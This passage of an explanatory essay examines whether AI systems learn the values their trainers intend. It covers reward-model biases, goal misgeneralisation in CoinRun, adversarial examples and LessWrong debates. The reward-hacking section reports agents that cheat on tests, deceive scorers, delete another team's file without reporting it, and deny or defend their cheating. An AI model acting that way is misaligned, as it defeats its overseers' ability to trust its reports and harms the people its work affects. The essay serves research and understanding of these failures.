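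Other corrections have had some success. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the signals meant to determine the reward from the rest, and reports rewards that stay almost level as maths answers get longer. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests another method by planting flattering phrases in part of the training data, so that flattery becomes a strong but unreliable sign of a good answer. A reward model trained in the standard way was generally the least accurate of those compared. However, when developers correct one bias, the language model may start exploiting another, a common danger that gives *Reward Bias Substitution* its title.

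Some of these faults are not shortcuts in the strict sense. If the people comparing answers like being agreed with, a reward model that favours agreement has learned their choices correctly, but those choices are not the ones the developers wanted. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the choices of an AI model, which was guided by written principles that explicitly discourage flattery. The reward model still gave flattery a positive weight. It is easier to inspect than most reward models because it adds up scores for named behaviours, so the researchers could see the weight and prevent it from being positive.

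Yudkowsky predicted this kind of problem when Hibbard proposed human agreement as the reward, although Yudkowsky's example was molecular loudspeakers playing sounds of approval. Reward models that favour agreement with mistaken users are a much milder case, and developers can find the fault through ordinary testing.

### Teaching a model what counts as an injury

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came close to directly testing whether a model can learn a human concept from labelled examples. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used the concept "someone gets injured". A language model continued short passages of fiction by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any continuation that introduced an injury. The researchers aimed to avoid even a single miss, as if each one were a catastrophe.

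The researchers started with about 166,000 labelled passages, mostly based on stories from a fan fiction website. They then ran three rounds of adversarial training, in which they looked for inputs that fooled the classifier and trained it on them. In the first round, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

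To be safe, the researchers blocked every continuation that the classifier scored above roughly 0.2%. On about 100,000 new passages, the final classifier missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. It also blocked 24.5% of the harmless passages, or about 24,000. This did little harm in practice, because the language model could generate another continuation, and human raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. But the very low miss rate came largely from blocking anything doubtful, so it is not evidence that the classifier had learned exactly which passages people would say contain an injury.

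The classifier trained without any adversarial examples also missed only two, so the ordinary test could not show whether the three rounds had helped. When contractors searched for failures, the final classifier was harder to fool. By hand, they needed an average of 20 minutes to fool the original classifier and 44 minutes to fool the final one. With the tool, they needed 13 and 26 minutes.

The network missed two injuries in 2,447 on an ordinary test, but a person with a good tool still found a failure about every 26 minutes. This supports the search claim on a small scale, because deliberate search found failures that random testing almost never did. Adversarial training slowed the search but did not stop it from finding failures.

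The failures that contractors found in the final classifier tended to be less serious, and more often implied an injury than described one. That impression comes from one researcher's ratings of ten examples for each classifier. Team members who used the tool themselves could still find failures that involved direct injury.

Some of the remaining errors involved borderline passages that people also find hard to classify. Labellers sometimes disagreed, and during training the researchers counted passages marked "unsure" as injuries. The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues thought that a larger one would do substantially better but would still leave them "in qualitatively the same situation". Their experiment cannot show whether that holds for the far larger models of 2026.

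### The coin at the end of the level

Models that act can also learn the wrong target even when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent, a neural network that controlled the character, was rewarded only for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall.

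The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent had the same kind of ambiguous evidence as the network that sorted stars and moons by position.

The number of coins it collected could have hidden this. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59% of the altered levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% in which an agent that ignored the coin would have run into it. A second agent continued training on the altered levels without any reward information from them, and learned to go for the coin. It used a form of concept extrapolation, the approach behind HappyFaces.

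Small changes to the training levels also helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level later found coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to that corner. This game needed more varied training than the previous one. Spreading the cheese over a larger region gradually improved the agent's performance, but it kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. In another maze game, the agent received a reward only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training. When they were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to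 collect them all, including those it had no use for.

Researchers with full access to the CoinRun agent still needed further experiments to work out what it had learned. It might have been running to the right or heading for the wall, which look the same in an ordinary level. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent also has a component called the critic, which predicts future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no difference to them. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different targets, running right and reaching the wall, instead of the intended target, the coin.

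These agents are tiny compared with a chatbot, and calling "run right" a goal is a way of describing what they do. Still, the experiment extends the selection claim from labels to actions. It also shows why a shortcut can matter more in an agent, because these agents competently went somewhere their trainers had not intended, whereas confused agents would have got stuck.

### Misunderstanding a task and exploiting its scoring

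Langosco and colleagues distinguish the CoinRun failure from failures caused by a badly chosen reward. Their agent was trained with the right reward but received little of it once the coin moved. A system trained with a faulty reward can receive a lot of it while doing something its makers don't want, like the chatbot trained on a reward model that gives long answers higher scores.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. This definition covers both a model that has learned the wrong idea of what people want and a model that has learned the right idea but pursues the score anyway. Better examples or clearer instructions can correct a wrong idea, but they are much less likely to help if the model already has the right one.

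Current AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code, vary widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

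Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, so even one company's models differ widely. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, and the uncertainty is large. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide to be due to chance.

The rates do not show why the agents cheated. In one of the test's examples, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. It may have taken "free up space" to be the whole task, or not noticed that the file was in use. It may equally have recognised that nobody would want the file deleted, but deleted it because that was the quickest way to finish. The files and the score would be the same in each case.

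A low rate is ambiguous too. An agent may leave a loophole alone because it is pursuing the task's intended goal, or because it failed to detect the loophole. Differences in ability probably explain little of the variation between models, though. In July 2026, CyberScoop reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat. The institute's researchers attributed the differences in cheating to how developers had trained the models.

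Researchers can learn more about why an agent cheats by changing what it knows about its makers' wishes. Misunderstanding is a plausible explanation if the agent cheats only when the instructions are vague, but a much weaker one if it continues after a clear warning. Efroni's test plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one, and it varies how much the instructions reveal about them.

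*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) also varied this information, in experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned only that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Some of them could reasonably have taken that information as permission. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and they too may have revised their idea of what was allowed.

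In experiments that changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". These agents are harder to excuse because, although they might not have understood why the work was rejected, they had evidence that someone did not want it.

Concealment also suggests that a cheating agent understands the intended task, since an agent has little reason to hide something it considers acceptable. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agents both went beyond the task and used some form of deception. Faisal reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test. An agent that sets out to deceive a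 scorer must in some sense distinguish a good score from a good result. However, these are selected incidents, so they cannot show how often cheating agents understand the intended task.

Asking the models is less helpful. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, models also failed to acknowledge the cheating, and fewer than half called it wrong when a user challenged them. A model might defend its conduct because it judges that conduct acceptable, or because training has taught it to give answers that make its work look good.

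A model can also have knowledge that doesn't affect its decision. The reward models that backed mistaken users could pick out the correct answer when the user suggested nothing. They had the relevant fact, but training had not made their output depend on it in every case where it should, so it would be misleading to say that they knew what their trainers wanted and chose to ignore it. Whether the cheating agents are a more elaborate version of this or something different is part of the dispute over what a capable AI would know and care about.

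## How do defenders and critics of the argument read this evidence?

Defenders and critics of the smiling-faces argument mostly accept the experiments on shortcuts. They disagree about what the results imply for a much more powerful AI, and about what Yudkowsky was claiming in 2008. Much of the debate has taken place in essays and comment threads on LessWrong, a forum he founded.

### Biased data and wrong objectives

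Gwern, who investigated the tank story, thinks it makes people worry about the wrong danger. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern accepts that the way people collect data can create spurious correlations (dataset bias) and gives real examples. In one, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich wanted a classifier to recognise 54 classes of insect. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heatmap showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects.

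Gwern considers such cases less serious than the tank story suggests. Developers usually start from a pretrained network, vary the brightness and colour of the training pictures, and look at heatmaps, so a network that had learned only to measure brightness would be unlikely to reach users. Classifiers also tend to get worse on new data rather than fail completely. In a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, an older type of classifier trained to recognise cars on ImageNet was 57% accurate on ImageNet's cars and 36% on those in another collection. Gwern adds that dataset bias tends to limit itself, because the mistakes a system makes in use can become new training examples.

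Gwern worries more about systems that learn the wrong objective well. If the reward is wrong, a better algorithm does more harm, and more representative data doesn't help. A flaw elsewhere in training may only slow the learning or make the result less accurate. Gwern therefore rejects Yudkowsky's illustration but shares his fear of a powerful system with a faulty goal.

The experiments with swapped backgrounds support Gwern on the first point, since most of those networks lost only part of their accuracy. The claim that bias limits itself is weaker, because it requires someone to notice the mistakes. A classifier that detects chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs will keep missing untreated patients until a doctor checks. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the mistakes appear too late for anyone to correct them.

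Gwern's distinction between biased data and a wrong objective also fails when developers derive the objective from data. If a reward model has learned to favour long answers, that shortcut becomes part of the chatbot's objective. Biased data can therefore produce a wrong objective, and better data can help correct it.

### Faces with noses

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that an AI's learned values would differ enough from human values to cause a disaster. Yudkowsky had argued elsewhere that human value is "fragile", meaning that if an AI's goals left out one thing, such as people's dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks human. A child drawing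 a face from memory might leave out the nose, just as a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, but image generators that learn from photographs almost never leave it out.

Grace argues that the gap between the values an AI learns and the values its trainers intended doesn't have to be zero, because people's values also differ, and even one person might arrive at different values depending on how a period of reflection went. She expects the gap to shrink with more data, and says she can't describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. She allows for one important exception, an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, because its real values could be almost anything.

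Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, was unimpressed by the faces: "Wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human." Image generators learn to produce typical faces, whereas an AI pursuing a goal would look for whatever satisfies the goal best. In his view, the fair comparison would be to search all possible pictures for the one that scores highest on a model that rates how face-like a picture is.

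People who sided with Grace answered that nobody has to run that search. Modern image generators produce samples that resemble their training data, and extra computing power makes the samples better, not more grotesque. A planning system could work the same way. People who sided with Soares replied that developers avoid the search because they know it would produce something horrible, which was his point. They also doubted that a system could far exceed human ability by imitating examples. Developers who want superhuman ability use reinforcement learning, which does push towards high scores.

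One of Grace's supporters mentioned an intermediate case. Some planning systems generate plans much as an image generator makes pictures, while a second model steers the process towards plans it scores highly. Stronger steering produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

The two sides are mostly talking about different uses of a learned concept. The generated faces are good evidence that a model can learn a concept accurately within the range of its examples, but Soares is asking about what lies beyond that range. Developers have some control over how far a system moves from familiar behaviour. When they train a chatbot on a reward model, for example, they penalise it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Grace's argument is therefore much more convincing for systems that stay close to familiar behaviour than for one that can rearrange a galaxy.

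### What did Yudkowsky claim in 2008?

Language models can now discuss human values sensibly, and critics have asked whether Yudkowsky predicted that AI would be unable to. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says this was never the worry. He wrote that he had been explaining for a decade that "the AI will of course know what you care about, but it won't care".

Good evidence supports his reading. In the email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky had already said that a superintelligence could certainly tell a smiley from a smile. In the comments on *Magical Categories*, he told Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, that a hostile AI would predict human approval very accurately because it would need to manipulate people. Its natural category would be "whatever makes humans approve", which includes bribes and lies. The AI would have no reason to work out what people would want if they knew the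 truth. Rob Bensinger of MIRI made a similar point in a 2013 essay about a genie that knows what you want but doesn't care.

Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, thinks the essay is more ambiguous. *Magical Categories* says that novices worry about how to make an AI obey, but that the real problem is "one of communication". It says programmers have to convey categories such as "good", which no training data can fully mark out. On this reading, the AI fails to care about the right thing because its programmers couldn't convey it. Davis argues that the strategic picture changes if labelled data turn out to convey "good" much better than people expected in 2008, though he doesn't conclude that alignment is easy or that humanity will survive.

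Davis also thought later work had undermined the essay's chess example. Yudkowsky had ridiculed the idea of training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves so that it could generate winning ones. Davis said this was basically how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from games against itself. Habryka replied that the passage was still roughly right, because DeepMind's systems also searched through possible moves. Another participant quoted DeepMind's results for AlphaGo, an earlier program that plays Go. Without any search, one of its networks won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level. So Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about what a network could learn from examples of play, even if search made these programs much stronger.

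Habryka accepted that Davis had found better quotations than earlier critics, and that Yudkowsky's position might have shifted between 2008 and 2013. He also thought that Yudkowsky, like most people, had not expected the AIs of 2022 to grasp vague human concepts so well while they were still bad at many other things. But he denied that these AIs understood "goodness" in the sense that matters. He argued that people's values would change if they reflected for long enough, and that even a very intelligent person can't predict how.

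The two readings are compatible if the concept that becomes the AI's goal differs from the concepts it learns later. Its makers may fail to convey "smile" while they are setting the goal. Years later, the AI may fully understand what they meant but have no reason to adopt that meaning. This version of the argument depends heavily on when the AI comes to understand human concepts. If it does so while it is still weak, its makers could use that understanding to build the goal, an opportunity Yudkowsky did not expect them to have.

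### Barnett's challenge

Matthew Barnett builds a fuller criticism on this point in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He grants that MIRI's researchers always expected a superintelligence to understand people, but says they also expected trouble with "value identification", the separate task of producing a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones and that programmers can use. An AI's private understanding isn't enough for this, because the AI might lie or stay silent.

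Barnett thought GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving that problem. People could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer, and it generally did what they meant instead of following their words literally. He expected later models to judge outcomes about as well as an average person. He claimed only that one of two supposedly hard problems had turned out easier than MIRI thought, not that GPT-4 cared about human values.

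Barnett's evidence includes a 2017 talk in which Soares described a scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic as a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett also quotes Bensinger admitting that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to use language at the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

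Yudkowsky answers that he was always talking about getting a concept into an AI's preferences, not its knowledge. Barnett had relied on Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which a man asks a genie to get his mother out of a burning building and the genie throws her out. Yudkowsky later added a note to the essay, and a reviewer of Barnett's post summarises the new reading as a point about how much information it takes to specify human values. Another reviewer found it implausible to deny that the essay was a parable about AI. Barnett wrote a year later that careless wording had led people to misread him. He restated his main point as the behavioural claim that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended and do not pursue them to a destructive extreme.

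Barnett is right that this is evidence against part of the older picture, since a model that can judge outcomes before it is dangerous is more useful than one that learns to do so too late. But judging outcomes as well as an average person may not be enough if a powerful optimiser uses those judgements as its goal. His post mentions "edge instantiation", where an optimiser chooses extreme cases that satisfy a goal in ways nobody wanted, and says LessWrong discussed it at length in its early days. The chatbots that learned to write longer answers for a reward model showed a mild form of it. Asking GPT-4 about ordinary outcomes doesn't test for this problem.

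### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their current position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's main claim is that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. The fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", discusses why an AI trained to be helpful might still want the wrong things (*Resources for Chapter 4*, the book's online supplement).

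A supplement to that chapter, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, responds to an experiment that seems to favour the critics. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws, and the models also began to praise Nazism and behave badly in other unrelated ways. This suggests that the models have something like a general concept of good behaviour, which training can strengthen or weaken as a whole. Yudkowsky and Soares call the result only slightly good news, and mainly for weaker AIs.

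They give two reasons for caution. First, they doubt that the model's concept is really goodness. It may, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus. They also point to Llama 2, an older model that refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that this was unethical. Second, they argue that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. For example, ChatGPT would encourage a psychotic person's delusions even though it would say that nobody should.

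Yudkowsky and Soares still defend more than "it knows but doesn't care". They also doubt the learned concept itself, and expect that a learned concept of goodness would give bad results if a superintelligence pursued it hard enough. This doubt matters for the dispute over the 2008 argument because it is much the same as the old claim about smiles.

*alignment is proven tractable* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same experiment. It divides alignment into choosing values, getting them into a machine, keeping them there, and making sure they give acceptable results in a very wide range of situations. It mainly argues that developers have made real progress on the second task, because they can now describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language and train a model to follow the description. Models that learn from human writing also start with roughly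 human values, which the essay calls "an unexpected gift".

The essay calls the problem tractable, not solved. Users can still trick models into dropping their values, and a model that forgets everything when a conversation ends is the easiest kind to keep aligned. The essay goes too far in saying that much, if not all, earlier thinking about AI risk assumed that nobody could convey their values to a computer, since Hibbard proposed in 2001 that machines should learn them.

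In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a different complaint, that the book's story of doom can't be falsified. They have a stake, since they published the reply on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, and open it by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. The complaint is fair to the extent that no experiment today can show what a superintelligence would do. But researchers can test whether a learned concept gives strange results when something searches hard for high scores.

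### Has Hibbard's prediction come true?

Hibbard expected that by the time people could build a superintelligence, they would have a recogniser more accurate than any human. This prediction looks more plausible now than it did in 2006. Some vision models do almost as well as people on tests of overall shape, and an assistant that can discuss pictures could very probably explain why a molecular smiley face is not a human smile. People also can't build a superintelligence yet, so the prediction could still come true.

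Tests with altered pictures, such as a dog with five legs, count against critics of the argument so far, because leading models made mistakes that people rarely make. But the designers made those pictures to target a particular weakness, so the results may not show how often the models make such mistakes on ordinary pictures.

Showing that a current model can correctly label a drawing of a smiley face would not settle much, because Yudkowsky never thought this was hard. Hibbard made a stronger claim, that the recogniser would "certainly not be fooled", which covers every input an optimiser might produce, including ones no person would think of drawing. To test that claim, researchers have to search for inputs that fool the recogniser.

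### Inputs found by search

They have done this with adversarial examples, inputs found by deliberate search that a model misclassifies although they look normal to people. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024) explains how the search works. Training calculates how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect its error, and the same mathematics can calculate the effect of changing each pixel. An attacker can therefore slightly lighten some pixels and darken others until the network confidently gives a wrong answer, while the picture looks the same to a person.

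One explanation is that the network is using real information that people don't notice. Davis describes a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues that supports this. Suppose researchers alter pictures of birds until a network classifies them as bicycles, and alter pictures of bicycles until it classifies them as birds. They train a new network on the altered pictures alone, using the first network's outputs as labels. Every label looks wrong to a person, but the new network does well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures of birds and bicycles. The invisible changes must therefore contain patterns that help distinguish the two classes. If so, an adversarial example exploits a kind of shortcut.

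*Adversarial Spheres* points to another cause. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point in a high-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million test points. But its boundary was wrong in most directions, so a search could find points on one sphere that it assigned to the other. These errors came from an inexact boundary that worked for almost every randomly drawn point, not from reliance on a misleading cue.

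Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in 2018 about whether more computing power would fix this. Yudkowsky expected networks to keep "weird squiggles" in the boundaries of their concepts, which a powerful intelligence could find. He did not think anyone would have a competitive method that avoided them by the time people tried to build human-level AI through machine learning. Christiano thought that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly most likely just takes a larger network and more data than classifying most pictures correctly. Given enough of both, he expected adversarial training to work, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

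Adversarial training of the kind Christiano meant, which Madry and colleagues formalised, minimises

the average over training pictures of [the highest loss that any change of size ε or less can cause]

instead of the average loss on the pictures themselves. For every picture, a search first finds the most harmful small change, and training then adjusts the network to resist it.

Davis thinks a later experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo gives some support to Christiano. They trained networks to resist changes of up to size 10, on a scale where two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. They then searched for changes of up to size 30 that would alter the networks' answers. The changes they found made one animal look like another both to the networks and to people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The networks'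 concepts had therefore become more like people's.

A reader of Davis's essay objected that adversarial training may correct particular errors without fixing their cause. The method also requires developers to decide in advance what an attacker can do, and it assumes that a picture close to a labelled one deserves the same label. Neither assumption fits a superintelligence that can rearrange matter. The objection seems right for molecular smiley faces, because they are not slightly altered photographs of people. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues also shows that a search can find pictures that mislead people, which would make human judgement a less reliable safeguard in a plan like Hibbard's, where people keep correcting the machine.

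### Noise that a network accepts as a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli searched much further from ordinary photographs. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step until a network was more than 90% confident that the image belonged to a chosen class, such as "cat". They repeated this many times for each of ten classes. The images had the same format as CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all.

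The researchers then measured in how many independent directions the accepted pictures varied. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is

(sum of λᵢ)² / (sum of λᵢ²)

where λᵢ is the amount of variation in direction *i*. If the pictures vary equally in two directions and not at all in the rest, the result is 2² / 2 = 2. If they vary equally in all 3,072 directions, it is 3,072.

The result was about 3,060 for a standard network with 95% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A second measure estimates how many numbers are needed to describe a position within the set. It was at least 500 for the network's pictures and about 20 for the photographs. The pictures that the network confidently accepted as cats looked like noise.

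Salvatore and colleagues think this explains why adversarial examples are so easy to find. In a simplified model, the accepted pictures form an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) with *d* dimensions inside a space of *D* dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is roughly (*D* − *d*)/6, plus an amount that depends on the ellipsoid's size. With *D* = 3,072, the first term is about 510 if *d* is 10 but only 2 if *d* is 3,060. A set that varies in almost every direction therefore lies close to almost every picture, including photographs of dogs.

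They tested this on 18 networks, most of them trained to resist adversarial examples. The sets of pictures that the more robust networks accepted had fewer dimensions, as the theory predicts. This correlation doesn't prove that the number of dimensions causes the weakness. The most robust networks still scored about 250 on the main measure and 150 on the second, far above real photographs. One of them classified about 71% of pictures correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range. For a few classes with the lowest scores, though, the search produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

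The comparison with photographs probably makes people and networks look more different than they are. A photograph of a cat with faint speckles all over it still looks like a cat, and the speckles can vary in thousands of directions, so people would also accept far more pictures as cats than there are cat photographs. The pictures that the networks classified as cats are simpler evidence of a difference, because they look like noise that nobody would mistake for a cat.

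The team also tested CLIP. For a vague description such as "an image of a cat", CLIP usually gives matching photographs a similarity score of about 0.3, and it gives plain noise about 0.25. The team searched for pictures that scored at least 0.6. For "a photo of a bedroom", the results looked like noise and varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. Using a string of meaningless letters as the description gave much the same result.

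This is very close to the search Soares asked for, and it came out as he expected. The highest-scoring images it found for "bedroom" got about twice the CLIP score that photographs usually get, and they looked nothing like a bedroom. An optimiser maximising CLIP's score for "smile" would probably produce static instead of the tiny smiley faces in Yudkowsky's example. That would be a stranger mistake, since people can at least see what a smiley face has in common with a smile.

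Training on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures did not by itself make CLIP hard to fool, which counts against a simple version of Hibbard's prediction. The result is weaker evidence about his 2004 design, in which people keep correcting the recogniser. For the most robust networks, which learned from a similar kind of correction, the figure fell from about 3,060 to about 250. Christiano can take some encouragement from that drop. But Yudkowsky's forecast has held up for every network in the study, eight years after he made it. Nobody has yet shown whether the leading multimodal models of late 2026 have the same weakness.

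### Extending a concept to a new situation

Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of Aligned AI, the company behind HappyFaces, thinks current models lack an ability that people have. In August 2026 he argued that people can notice when a situation is unlike anything they know, work out which concepts are relevant, and weigh those concepts to reach a verdict. He thinks language models are good at the last step but unreliable at the first two, and that developers have compensated with more data and human supervision without supplying the missing ability.

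Armstrong argues that the gap is more serious for values than for factual beliefs. An AI can test its beliefs against the world and drop a concept such as "money" if it isn't useful, but only human judgement can correct its values. An AI might therefore become very capable and still extend "human" or "harm" to new cases in ways that people would reject. He wants the ability to extend values to new cases to be part of an AI's goals from the start, because a powerful AI could work out what people would have wanted and still pursue something else.

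His example comes from a story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes responds by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described a similar scene to Claude Fable 5, in which someone had grabbed the chicken by the neck, but he called the chicken a "fellow" who was small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude concluded that the fellow was human. It brought up Plato and Diogenes and suggested that the objector should have used a plucked bird, but did not raise the possibility that the fellow was one.

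Armstrong's example is weak evidence of a difference between models and people, because he did not report giving the same text to people, and many of them would probably have pictured a man too. He admits that the wording was misleading but says he intended this, because future AIs will also have to deal with misleading descriptions. A commenter objected that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, which gave them many thousands of bits of information, while a phrase like "a featherless biped" gives a language model fewer than a hundred. Armstrong replied that adding a system to describe the scene would solve this case but fail in some other unfamiliar one, and pointed to self-driving cars, which he said still need human oversight.

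Another commenter agreed that language models generalise less well than people, but thought critics exaggerate the gap. He suggested household robots as a better test than most benchmarks, because robots in homes keep encountering unfamiliar situations and developers have less data to train them on. He also pointed out that an AI could get better at handling new situations without getting better at extending human values to them. Armstrong agreed and said this was the problem he wanted to solve.

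Armstrong conceded that both sides can read the record as confirming their view. Optimists see models improving at one task after another, while he sees developers fixing individual failures and then encountering new ones. A fairer test would compare people and models on the same unfamiliar cases, chosen before anyone knew where either would fail, and measure whether the gap between them closes without training on similar examples.
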